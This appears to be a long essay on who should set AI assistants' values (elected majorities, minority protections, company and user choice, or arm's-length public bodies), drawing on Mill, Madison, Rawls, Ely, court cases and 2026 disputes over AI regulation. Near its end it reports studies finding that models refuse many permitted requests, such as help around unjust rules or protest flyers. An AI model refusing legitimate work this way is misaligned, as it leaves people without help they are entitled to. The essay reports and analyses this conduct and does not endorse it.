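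Public opinion leaned against the officials' position. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February poll of 1,976 US adults, in which 53% would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies must give the military full access. YouGov (2026) also found that more people supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools. A defender of majority rule can reply that a poll is not a vote, and that people who want these limits can elect a Congress that will enact them. But that reply works only if the government is carrying out what Congress enacted.

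### Statutes and executive orders

Michael appealed to Congress, but the demand for unrestricted lawful use came from Hegseth, who had told the department in a January memo to require such use in every AI contract. That weakens the argument, because the reasons to trust majorities are mostly reasons to trust elected legislatures.

When a legislature passes a statute, nearly all voters, including those who backed the losing party, have representatives who take part. Opponents can propose amendments, question ministers and make supporters defend the policy in public. An executive order needs only one signature, and May's theorem doesn't directly support it because nobody votes on the proposal. Waldron's argument doesn't directly support it either, because he defends assemblies in which people who disagree confront one another. An order may also lack the public access that Kolt and colleagues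 value in lawmaking.

Presidents also win elections, and because legislatures can't settle every detail, they pass statutes that leave some decisions to officials. An order made under such a statute has some of the statute's authority, within the statute's limits. The next government can also cancel an order more easily than it can repeal a statute, which is some comfort to the losing side. Trump, for example, cancelled Biden's order on AI.

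Judges have disagreed about how far Congress's authority reached in Anthropic's case. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Hegseth's designation went beyond the statute he had used and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. She held that the department could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the majority's concern that overly constrained models might shut down during military operations.

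According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree.

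A president can reasonably use an order to decide what federal agencies buy, which is roughly what Trump's order on "woke AI" does, but a rule about what assistants say to the whole public should come from a legislature. Leaving aside which level of government should act, Colorado's replacement AI law has a better claim to democratic authority than the FTC's draft statement because the state's legislature passed it.

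### Elections, or some other democratic process?

Even if the public should have a say in an assistant's values, it need not be through an election. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare letting the affected people choose an AI system's values with letting moral experts choose them. They count voting, selection by lot and deliberation as potentially democratic, so their arguments could equally support a citizens' assembly.

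The first argument for letting the elected majority decide is that democracy gives better results. People may know their own interests better than experts do, but this needs proof in each case, since voters sometimes seem to choose against their interests. Large groups may also be more likely to find the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if its members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Real voters rarely meet those conditions. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that we need democracy because we can't be sure there is one.

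Steingrüber and Baum see more promise in an argument about coercion. If an assistant refuses to buy meat for its user because of somebody else's moral views, the people who set its values may be restricting that user's freedom, and a democratic decision might justify the restriction. The argument succeeds only if:

- an assistant's values can coerce its users;
- the coercion would otherwise be wrong;
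- a democratic process can justify it; and
- rule by experts can't prevent or justify it.

They find problems with all four. Users who can easily switch to another assistant, or buy the meat themselves, are not being coerced. A democratic process also rests on its own moral assumptions, such as the equality of voters, which some people may reject. They recommend combining expert judgement with public input, and adding safeguards against AI monopolies and against assistants that all share the same values.

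When users can choose among assistants with different values, no single company coerces them, so an elected government can't cite coercion as its reason to step in. A law that gives every large assistant the same slant takes away some of that choice, and the government would then need a democratic justification for a restriction it had created itself. The majority's case is stronger where one assistant dominates, or where people have to use a particular one for work or public services.

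### The verdict on "patriotic AI"

On the majoritarian view, the government in the invented case may pass its law because the election was free and fair, the legislature followed its normal procedure, and the opposition can campaign for repeal. The narrow margin makes no difference, since under May's conditions a 52% majority wins just as an 80% majority does. The law also restricts users only slightly, because it covers only the default.

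The campaign promise adds little to this case. May, Waldron and Christiano defend a legislature's right to decide, and that right would be much the same if "patriotic AI" had never appeared in a manifesto. The government therefore doesn't have to show that its voters wanted this particular law, which the political scientist Robert Dahl doubted an election could show. But these arguments would give the government little support, however large its majority, if it had bypassed the legislature and imposed the same default by decree or by a telephone call to the companies.

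## The case for limits that protect minorities

Anyone who thinks a 52% majority may set an AI assistant's values has to say whether any values are off limits, even to a 99% majority. Christiano held that majorities lose their authority when they publicly treat some citizens as inferiors. Other writers go further and exclude some matters of opinion and belief from any vote. Some of them think governments should not steer opinion at all. Others hold that a law needs reasons the losing side could accept, or that a majority must not tamper with the process that could remove it from power.

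### Mill and Madison on majorities and opinion

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that even an elected government needs limits, because the people who exercise power are not always the people who live under it. The will of the people, he wrote, is in practice the will of their most numerous or most active part, which may want to oppress the rest. Mill was answering reformers who thought such limits unnecessary because a nation would not oppress itself.

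Mill would let society coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, which leaves room for most floor rules. He was stricter about the control of opinion, writing that "the power itself is illegitimate" and that it is at least as harmful when the public supports it. He argued that suppressing an opinion keeps people from correcting a mistake if the opinion is true, and from gaining a clearer understanding by arguing against it if it is false.

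One objection is that governments have to act on uncertain beliefs all the time, as when they set taxes or go to war. Mill agreed, but thought that people are entitled to act on a belief only if others have been free to challenge it. A government that suppresses challenges to a belief it is acting on therefore loses its grounds for confidence in that belief.

Supporters of "patriotic AI" might say they care less whether a favourable history is true than whether it holds the country together. People made similar claims about religion in Mill's day. He replied that an opinion's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth.

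The invented law doesn't silence anyone, though, since users can still ask for a critical account. Mill's remarks on education fit it better than his remarks on censorship. He wanted the state to make sure children were educated, but not to run most schools, because state schooling moulds people to suit whoever holds power, including "the majority of the existing generation". He would accept state schools as one experiment among many competing ones. He also thought examinations on religion or politics should test whether pupils know who holds an opinion and on what grounds, without requiring them to agree. By this standard, a state-funded patriotic assistant might be tolerable as one among several, but the state should not impose the same default on every large assistant.

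Mill's rule is stricter than what most democracies practice. Many teach a national curriculum in state schools, and few people regard that as tyranny.

James Madison was more worried about how majorities form. In *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay urging Americans to adopt their new constitution, he defined a faction as a group of citizens, possibly a majority, united by a passion or interest that conflicts with other people's rights or the common good. Voters can defeat a minority faction, but a majority faction can use the government to pursue its aims. Madison thought it impracticable to cure this by giving every citizen the same opinions, passions and interests, because people who are free to reason will disagree.

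Madison preferred a large republic with so many competing interests that an oppressive majority would seldom form and would struggle to organise if it did. He was thinking largely of property, such as debtors voting to cancel their debts, but he also mentioned religious sects that might take over one state without spreading to the others. A law on AI assistants' defaults would bypass this protection because it would reach every region at once. It would also be a mild attempt to make opinion uniform, which Madison thought impossible.

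### Groups that keep losing

Madison's remedy works only if majorities change. Imagine two countries that each have 100 voters and hold ten votes on how AI assistants should treat contested subjects. In each country, 30 of the voters always vote together.

In the first country, the other 70 people also always vote together, so the group of 30 loses all ten votes 70 to 30. In the second country, the other 70 people form two groups of 35 that disagree on every odd-numbered vote. The group of 30 sides with the first group three times and the second twice, winning 65 to 35 each time. On even-numbered votes, the two larger groups unite and beat it 70 to 30.

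| Country | Group | Votes won out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70 people | 10 |
| First | 30 people | 0 |
| Second | 35 people | 8 |
| Second | 35 people | 7 |
| Second | 30 people | 5 |

Each vote follows majority rule, and anyone who saw only the second vote in each country could not tell the countries apart. On average, people get the result they want 70% of the time in the first country and 67.5% in the second, so the first looks slightly better, even though 30 of its citizens never get their way.

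Those 30 citizens are a persistent minority. Losing voters are supposed to accept a policy because they may win next time, but this group has no such prospect. Mill thought religious toleration began when sects in much the same position saw that they would never become majorities and had to ask for permission to differ.

A group can lose votes repeatedly without being treated unjustly. A party that wants to abolish all taxes, for example, may lose every vote because it persuades nobody else. Repeated defeat is more troubling if people belong to the group by birth or faith, and if the votes concern how others see them. It is also harder to excuse if the majority could easily have accommodated the group. Everyone in a country has to drive on the same side of the road, but an assistant can give different users different answers.

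### Reasons that other citizens could accept

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the philosopher John Rawls (1997) argued for limits on different grounds. He thought that people in free societies will always hold conflicting but reasonable religious and philosophical beliefs, so they should settle the most basic political questions with reasons that don't depend on any one of those beliefs. In his view, officials use political power properly only if they sincerely think their reasons are sufficient and reasonably think that other citizens, as free and equal people, might also accept them.

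It is not enough for the losers to understand the reasons. Rawls's example is Michael Servetus, a sixteenth-century theologian who could understand why the Protestant reformer John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places public reason between consent and truth. A law must be justifiable to the people it binds, but they needn't have consented to it. If officials and citizens reason as Rawls describes, the majority's decision binds even those who think another law would have been better. Rawls therefore defends majority rule but restricts the reasons it may rest on.

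A government that justified "patriotic AI" by saying that God had chosen the nation would fail this test. A government that made assistants treat religion as superstition would fail too, because Rawls considered secular philosophies no more suitable than religious ones as a basis for law. A better reason for patriotic AI would be that citizens need to know some common history to govern themselves together, though this supports only teaching history without a slant. It is hard to think of a reason for slanting history that would be acceptable to a family whose grandparents the state had expelled.

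Rawls applied the test only to what he called constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, which include basic rights and liberties. On other questions, legislators may vote according to their wider beliefs. A ban on critical accounts of the past would clearly affect a basic liberty, but a default that users can change with one sentence might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers doubt whether anyone can draw this line, since almost everything a government does affects people's rights or resources.

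His test also applies to officials and candidates, not to the media or private associations. It would stop a government from imposing Catholic teaching on every assistant, but it would let a Catholic charity build an assistant that argued from Catholic teaching throughout.

### When the winners shape the voters

The legal scholar John Hart Ely made an argument that majoritarians may find harder to dismiss, because it starts from their own commitment to elections. He presented it in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978) and developed it in his book *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). Ely thought judges should mostly leave policy to elected politicians and step in when the democratic process itself breaks down. This happens in two ways. Those in power may block the channels of political change to keep themselves in and their opponents out, or representatives of the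 majority may keep disadvantaging some minority out of hostility or prejudice, even though everyone has a vote.

A law about what assistants say on political subjects could cause the first kind of breakdown:

1. A party wins an election and passes a law on how assistants discuss politics.
2. Companies change their defaults, so that people who ask about the government's record get answers that the government has shaped.
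3. Some of these people come to think better of the government, or never hear about a failure that would have bothered them.
4. The same people then vote on whether the government should stay in office.
5. If it wins, it can present the result as fresh public approval of the law.

Suppose that discontent would have cut the party's vote from 52% to 49% in a two-party race. If the altered answers win back two in every hundred voters, the party stays in office with 51%. A small shift can therefore decide a close election, but it is unclear whether assistants can shift that many votes, because the effects researchers have measured vary a good deal.

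The majoritarian argument that voters can always repeal a bad law is weaker if the law influences those voters. Judges could strike the law down on this ground without claiming better values than the public's or deciding what a good account of the country's history would contain.

The argument applies best to answers about elections, candidates and the government's record. It has less force against a rule on how assistants describe a medieval war, unless the governing party's popularity depends on that war. According to Middle Tennessee State University's profile of Ely, he wanted the Supreme Court to focus less on absolutist readings of free speech and other rights, and more on making democracy work better. His theory therefore protects opinions unrelated to politics less than Mill's does.

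Companies can also sway voters, but a government that says it is only correcting their slant has its own re-election at stake. It could expose the slant with a disclosure rule instead.

Because Ely was concerned with prejudice, his theory protects minority groups as well as opposition parties. If legislators chose the "patriotic AI" law because they despised the people the state had expelled, a court following Ely would have reason to intervene even if the law had no effect on the next election. The group would have to show more than repeated defeats, though, because groups also lose for reasons other than prejudice.

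### What a majority would put into an assistant

Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* (2026) applies the old worry about majorities to current demands for "democratic" AI, and contrasts two ideas of democracy. In a pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of the government without forcing one another to live by a single moral or religious vision. In a homogenising democracy, people assume the good majority already agrees on the right values, and reorganise society around them.

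Masley asks readers to imagine a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land and build a mosque. If residents vote on every new building, the mosque will probably lose, because most of them think it would promote a false religion. Local control over building would let the Catholic majority decide where Muslims may worship, even though such control sounds fair.

Masley thinks AI models would become "way more conservative" if the public voted on their values, although some people who want more democratic AI expect it to become more progressive. A model built to match the median American would be unsure about evolution. Masley also cites a poll in which more Americans viewed Jefferson Davis, the president of the slaveholding Confederacy, positively than negatively, though some respondents may have confused him with Thomas Jefferson.

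The contrast with the companies' stated values would be even sharper worldwide. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a workshop paper (Kazeev and Phan, 2026), estimates that well over two billion adults live in countries where surveys find that most people reject homosexuality. About 30% of adults around the world think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment.

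These figures are a reason for advocates of majority control to check what the majority thinks first, but they don't show that the majority has no right to decide. Masley openly prefers the values of educated city dwellers on many subjects and is happy that assistants reflect them, so a conservative could reasonably ask why those values should be the default. Masley more fairly suggests that communities with radically different beliefs should each have their own powerful models, none of them presented as representing everybody. This would help a persistent minority only if it could afford to build a model.

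### A floor that majorities cannot lower

Kazeev and Phan propose that developers train all models to meet a non-negotiable minimum standard. The standard requires a model to try to solve the user's problem competently while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Unlike a floor rule, it deliberately overrides some popular attitudes. In a country where most people tolerate bribery, for instance, an assistant would still refuse to help arrange a bribe.

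Supporters of limits that protect minorities want models to adapt where those limits don't apply. An assistant can follow local customs and present the range of reasonable views on questions such as economic growth versus conservation.

Sometimes the law requires a model to fall below the floor. Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require a model to omit information, such as the European "right to be forgotten", from laws that compel it to make a false statement. The right to be forgotten lets people have some information about themselves removed from search results. Developers should comply with such laws as narrowly as they legally can, and tell users about the legal requirement. If the law forbids them to mention it in a particular answer, they should publish a general description of the legal restrictions that affect their models.

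If a law compels a false statement, the model should decline to discuss the subject wherever silence is legal. Where the law requires it to speak, no answer can satisfy both the law and the floor, and the developer has to obey or leave the market. The floor doesn't cancel a statute or give anyone a legal right to disobey it, but a company that obeys by having its model make the false statement has violated the floor, however many people voted for the law.

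Kazeev and Phan argue that a fair process can still produce bad norms, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They accept that their own minimum standards come from a particular cultural tradition, but say that each can be checked against something other than popularity. For example, a statement is accurate if it matches reality, and the model is honest if what it says matches its own estimates.

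This protects people well against lies but less well against contempt. An accurate, honest and lawful assistant could still advise a woman to obey her husband in everything. Kazeev and Phan say that their floor would keep models from endorsing domestic violence or caste segregation, but it isn't obvious which of its four parts would rule out endorsing segregation where it is legal. A group that wants equal respect also needs a principle of equality. Kolt and colleagues mention one possible source for such a principle, international human rights law, which developers could follow when a country's own laws violate it.

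Current models seem ill-equipped to judge which laws deserve obedience. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested models from seven families with requests for help getting around unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules. The models declined 75% of the time, even when they discussed what was wrong with the rule and the request posed no other danger.

### Who draws the line?

Someone has to decide where each of these limits lies, and that person is usually unelected. Waldron's reply that judges also settle disagreements about rights by voting applies here. Doerfler and Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, add that there is little historical and no theoretical basis for believing that courts protect minorities better than legislatures do. They also reject Ely's belief that judges are better at policing the democratic process. Critics have long pointed out that judges can't identify a breakdown in democracy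 without relying on a contested view of how democracy should work.

Defenders of limits can answer that if a majority sets its own limits, it can remove them whenever they become inconvenient. Madison compared this to letting a man judge his own case. Waldron answers that everyone has a stake, but that does little to help the group of 30 in the first country, which could lose every vote on its own rights.

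A court's power to block a law is also narrower than a legislature's power to write one. A court that strikes down a rule about which viewpoints AI assistants can express can't choose what the assistants say instead. That choice returns to the companies that make them. The companies are also unelected, but they can't fine a competitor whose assistant gives a different answer.

Citizens and legislatures can set limits, as well as judges. Citizens can adopt them in a constitution, before they know whom the limits will protect, and amend them later if enough people agree. Legislatures can share power with minorities directly. Belgium's constitution, for instance, requires certain laws to win a majority within each language group as well as two-thirds of the votes overall. Doerfler and Moyn's criticism of courts doesn't apply to such arrangements. Kazeev and Phan suggest that developers publish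 each version of the floor with their reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. That is more open than current practice, but the developers would still make the final decision.

The objection is strongest against long, detailed lists of protected values, which would let a few judges or engineers settle questions that citizens reasonably disagree about. It is much weaker against a short list of things that governments may not do, such as making AI assistants lie or controlling what the assistants say about the opposition.

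### The limits applied to "patriotic AI"

Mill would reject the hypothetical law even though it covers only a default, because he wrote that all state attempts to bias citizens' conclusions on disputed subjects are evil. Winning 80% of the vote instead of 52% would not help the government's case, and in Mill's view might make matters worse.

Rawls's and Ely's theories are more likely to permit the law. Under Rawls's, the law might be acceptable if the default is too minor to affect a basic liberty, but not if the government also made critical accounts hard to obtain. Ely's would permit the law as long as it concerned only the distant past and did not arise from prejudice. If "the nation's history" included the governing party's last term in office, a court would have good reason to strike down the law, or at least that part of it.

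A company following Kazeev and Phan would read "favourably" as narrowly as it could. Its assistant might describe the country's achievements first, but it would still include the expulsions and tell users that the law had affected the answer. If the regulator then ordered the assistant to say that the expulsions never happened, it would have to refuse to discuss them. If the law also forbade silence, the company would have to choose between lying and leaving the country.

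Defenders of limits could accept a different law, one requiring assistants to set out the main accounts of disputed events and explain who holds them and why, much as Mill wanted examinations to do. The government could also fund its own patriotic assistant and let people decide whether to use it.

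## The case for leaving the choice to companies and users

A government that funds a patriotic assistant but lets people ignore it is no longer deciding for everyone. Some people would make that the general rule, because they think no public body, elected or not, should set an assistant's values on contested subjects. In their view, companies should offer the assistants they like, and users should choose among them.

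### Choosing separately instead of voting

The economist Milton Friedman compared markets to proportional representation in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), because people who want different things can each get their own choice in a market. Suppose 60 of 100 people want an assistant that describes their country's history favourably, and 40 want a critical one. A single rule can satisfy at most 60 of them, while two assistants, or one with a setting, can satisfy all 100. A persistent minority gains most, since it no longer has to win a vote.

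Users can also switch AI assistants more easily than citizens can leave a country. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can open Claude or Grok within a minute, whereas the philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language isn't really free to emigrate. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a submission from a technology policy think tank, adds that people can put the same question to several assistants and compare their slants. Companies also seem to respond to complaints. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, recalls that Google quickly revised its chatbot after the public criticised its ideologically charged false answers.

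Letting companies choose separately also limits the damage from mistakes. If one company slants its assistant, its competitors' users are unaffected, whereas a bad law affects everybody.

Friedman's example was the colour of a tie, which a buyer can see. An assistant's slant is harder to spot, especially for someone who asks because they don't know the answer. People who favour leaving the choice to users therefore have good reason to support disclosure rules.

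### Free speech law in the United States

American courts have given this view considerable support. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made schoolchildren salute the flag, which Jehovah's Witnesses had refused to do. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that officials have no power to decide "what shall be orthodox" in politics, religion or any other question of opinion. He also rejected the appeal to a mandate, writing that fundamental rights "depend on the outcome of no elections".

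*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is closer to the dispute about assistants. Texas and Florida had limited the power of large social media platforms to remove or demote posts, and Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a slant against conservatives. The Supreme Court's majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A government may not interfere merely to produce what it considers a better balance of private speech.

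The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts without finally deciding whether either law could stand. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a platform's owners still make an expressive choice if they leave the decisions to an AI model.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had privately hinted to insurers that she would go easier on them if they stopped doing business with the group. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not threaten a company with government action to make it suppress someone else's speech. An official may therefore call an AI assistant biased, but may not hint at investigating its developer to get its answers changed.

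Such a case is hard to win. An appeals court dismissed the claim against Vullo in 2025 because the law, when she acted, was not clear enough to make her personally liable. A bill from the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Ron Wyden would create a right to sue federal officials who coerce AI companies into changing what their models say, according to a joint submission by the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026).

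### Europe's duty to protect pluralism

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects the freedom to give and receive information, but it lets governments restrict that freedom more readily. A restriction must have a basis in law, be proportionate, and pursue an aim the Convention lists, such as protecting other people's rights. The European Court of Human Rights regards the state as the ultimate guarantor of pluralism, particularly in broadcasting. A European government may therefore sometimes pursue the aim that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Moody*.

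In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Moldova's decision to revoke the licence of a television channel whose news repeatedly favoured one party. The judges took into account that the channel could still publish online and could apply for a new licence after a year. The party was in opposition at the time, so the case also shows why a government might find a balance rule useful.

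By the same reasoning, a European government might be able to make large assistants present several parties' positions, but it would struggle to justify making them present only its own, since that would reduce pluralism. Judges might also allow less regulation of assistants than of television, because users ask for each answer and have more providers to choose from.

### What the state may ask of its suppliers

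Governments have more freedom when they buy something for their own use. The US Supreme Court has distinguished between conditions that define what public money pays for and conditions that use the money to control what the recipient says elsewhere.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to fund family planning projects on condition that they did not counsel patients about abortion. Clinics could still offer that counselling outside the funded project. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because an organisation can't profess one belief on the government's project and a contrary one in its own work.

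A government agency may require its staff's AI assistant to meet the government's definition of neutrality, but it may not make the supplier change what it sells to the public. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF accept that Trump's "woke AI" order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys.

This distinction is harder to apply when a company builds all its products on one model. Szóka and colleagues quote a purchasing rule, proposed in June 2026, that would require contractors to ensure that a model "is developed and monitored" according to the order's principles. A duty that covers development could affect how the model is trained, and therefore the assistant everyone else uses. *Rust* is the closer precedent if the company can comply by writing separate instructions for government users. But if the contract governs all the company's products, it looks more like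 the pledge against prostitution.

A government also may not cancel a contract to punish criticism. The Supreme Court established this in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case about a rubbish haulier who had criticised the county officials he worked for. The two rulings on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon differ on whether the government punished the company for its speech. Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* quotes Judge Lin's observation that the department's records cited the company's "hostile manner through the press". Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the appeals court in Washington attributed a separate supply chain risk designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech.

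### Whether an assistant's answers are speech

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned what the company did and said, so it didn't settle whether Claude's answers are protected speech. Other courts have begun to consider whether AI output is protected, with mixed results.

The ACLU (2026) cites two federal rulings that protect political content made with AI, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in California and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) in Hawaii. Both involved state restrictions on election deepfakes, so the speakers were people using AI as a tool. A closer comparison for AI companies is a 2014 case, described by ICLE, in which activists accused the Chinese search engine Baidu of censoring pro-democracy speech. A New York federal court held that Baidu's choice of search results was protected editorial judgment. The ruling helps AI companies, but the same right also protects companies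 whose choices most Americans would dislike.

A Florida federal court was more doubtful in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which a mother brought after her son became attached to a chatbot and killed himself. The judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. That right may matter more than the company's in the long run, because a law that slants the answers people get interferes with their access to information even if nobody at the company chose the words.

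The ACLU doesn't think everything a model does is speech. A tool that screens job applicants makes decisions, and ordinary discrimination law can apply to those decisions. In 2024 a federal court in California let a man who had been rejected for more than 100 jobs pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software had screened his applications. On this view, Colorado can regulate AI used in hiring and lending, but a legislature can't dictate what an assistant says about the nation's founders.

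### The objections to the FTC's proposal

The FTC's draft statement on "accuracy" drew the fullest version of these arguments because it would apply consumer law to assistants the public uses.

Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC has always policed advertising, not the content of media. In 1922 the Encyclopedia Americana promised "scholarly impartiality", and nobody expected a regulator to check its articles for bias. In 2004 the FTC's chair declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced", because an investigation would have required evaluating the news itself. The commission has acted against publishers over health claims, but mostly where evidence could plainly disprove them. For example, one company advertised a diabetes treatment as having "nothing to do with changing your diet", although part of the treatment was entirely about diet.

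In their view, a claim that Claude is "accurate" or that Grok is "truth-seeking" is more like the Fox slogan. A disclaimer wouldn't solve the problem either. The government can generally make companies disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products, but the draft would make them admit to an ideology.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF agree, and put more weight on who would judge what is true. The White House maintains that the 2020 election was stolen, so the groups doubt that its appointees could be neutral. They also point out that the FTC took no action against xAI when Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A later FTC could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines, and the groups say they would oppose that too. They support some disclosure rules, such as requiring companies to publish their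 system prompts, because the prompts already exist and publishing them doesn't require anyone to profess a belief.

The FTC responds in its official notice that it polices only deception. The draft treats a company's motive as irrelevant, whether that is profit or shaping public opinion. The law firm BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026) notes that all but one of the draft's examples are hypothetical.

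This answer works for some cases. If a company advertised that it gave its model no political instructions, but had told it in the system prompt to favour one party, the FTC could compare the claim with the prompt without deciding which party was right. But the draft covers more than provable lies. It also relies on what consumers supposedly expect, and its evidence for those expectations is thin. Szóka and colleagues found that the draft relies on a report that only 8.7% of Claude users check important facts. The FTC infers that the rest trust the assistant to serve their objectives, but those users may just be busy or lazy.

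### A few companies set the defaults

The main objection to leaving the choice to users is that they have few real alternatives. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about 64% of visits to AI chatbot websites in early January 2026, and Google's Gemini about 21%. The estimate leaves out apps and assistants built into other software. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share. These two companies alone bring the total above 4,500, and a market is highly concentrated above 1,800 under the 2023 US merger guidelines.

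ChatGPT's share had been about 87% a year earlier, so users do switch. But they may not find much difference between assistants. For *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century, and used the answers to show that assistants differ. Yet all three put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King, and their answers differed only in whether they also named Henry Ford or Albert Einstein.

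*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports a larger test in which Meta's Oversight Board, working from Australia, asked ten commercial models for material such as protest flyers about various governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political criticism and 14% of requests about countries that allow it. The Board could not determine why. Because the models shared this pattern, an Australian who wants to protest against China's government might switch assistants and still be refused.

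Competing companies can end up offering the same product even when nobody intends it. The economist Peter Steiner showed this for radio in 1952, and his reasoning also applies to AI assistants. Suppose 80 of 100 users want one kind of assistant and 20 want another, and that companies offering the same kind share its users equally. Two companies that both serve the majority get 40 users each, so neither has a reason to switch to the minority. If three companies already serve the majority, a fourth would get 20 users from either group. Only when four serve the majority would a new company do better by serving the minority, because it would get 20 users instead of 16.

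A company that offers an AI assistant can serve both the majority and the minority more easily than a radio station can, because it can let users change the settings, although the minority still has to know that the setting exists.

Defenders of user choice reply that governments should address concentration through competition policy, not by controlling what AI says. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly left governments free to enforce competition law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF urge the FTC to do so. In 2025, the judge in the US government's search monopoly case barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. Governments could also require companies to let users take their saved chats and preferences to a competitor.

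Competition enforcement is a better remedy for concentration than a viewpoint rule, since a government that replaces two companies' defaults with its own makes concentration worse. But competition cases take years, and more companies may not bring more variety if they all train their models in similar ways.

### "Patriotic AI" without a law

On this view, a government must not choose the default for every large assistant, so the hypothetical law is wrong whether the government won 52% or 90% of the vote, and whether the slant is mild or severe. The government may still buy a patriotic assistant for its own offices, publish its own account of the past, and prosecute a company that lies about its product.

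An American court would very probably strike the law down, because the state would be choosing a viewpoint and making private companies present it first, even if users could still ask for a critical account. The outcome under the European Convention is less certain, because the European Court of Human Rights would weigh the law's purpose against how little it restricts. A slant in one direction would be hard to defend as pluralism, but a duty to present several accounts of the past might survive.

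The 52% who voted for the party don't need the law to get what the party promised. If many of them want an assistant that expresses pride in the country, a company can sell them one, and the other 48% can use something else.

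## The case for public bodies at arm's length, and the record of public broadcasting

Supporters of arm's-length bodies hope to avoid two outcomes: a few companies choosing an AI assistant's values because governments leave them to the market, or the winners of the last election choosing them by imposing viewpoint rules. Under their approach, an elected government would found an institution, fund it and set its purpose, but ministers would then stay out of its decisions about content. Many democracies have run broadcasters this way for decades, with mixed results.

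### Why a winning party might hold back

Under this arrangement, voters still decide matters such as whether to have a public broadcaster, how much to spend on it and which languages it should use, through parliament, but not what it reports about the government. This addresses Ely's worry that the winners of one election will use their power over information to win the next.

A party that has just won might accept an arm's-length public broadcaster out of self-interest. Suppose that controlling the broadcaster gives the party in office 1 point per term and takes 2 points from its rival, and that both score zero if neither interferes. If one party takes control, it gains a point now, but every later winner will do the same. A party that expects to win half of all future elections then loses half a point per term on average. After two more terms, these expected losses cancel its initial gain,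 and they continue to grow after that.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a party that expects to win 80% of future elections gains 0.4 points per term by taking control of the broadcaster, so it has no selfish reason to hold back. This may explain why independent broadcasters do best where parties take turns in office. They are least secure when the public needs them most, under a party that expects to stay in power.

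The staff of an arm's-length body, like a company's, are unelected and may share a political outlook. Supporters reply that parliament can revise the body's purpose and require it to answer complaints. Neither power protects viewers from a bias that the staff and the complaints officers share.

### How the BBC works

The BBC's constitution is a royal charter, which the monarch grants on ministers' advice after a debate in Parliament. The UK government's *Britain's Story* (2025), a consultation paper on the next charter, states that the current one took effect in 2017 and expires on 31 December 2027. It lists providing impartial news as the first of the BBC's purposes.

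Households that watch live television or the BBC's streaming service pay a licence fee, currently £180 a year. This keeps the BBC out of the annual government budget, but ministers set the fee and have often frozen it. Partly because of these freezes, and partly because fewer households pay, the BBC's income from the fee has fallen by more than 30% in real terms in a decade.

Ministers fill five of the ten non-executive seats on the BBC's board, including the chair's. The board chooses the other members and the director general, who runs the BBC and has the final say on what it broadcasts.

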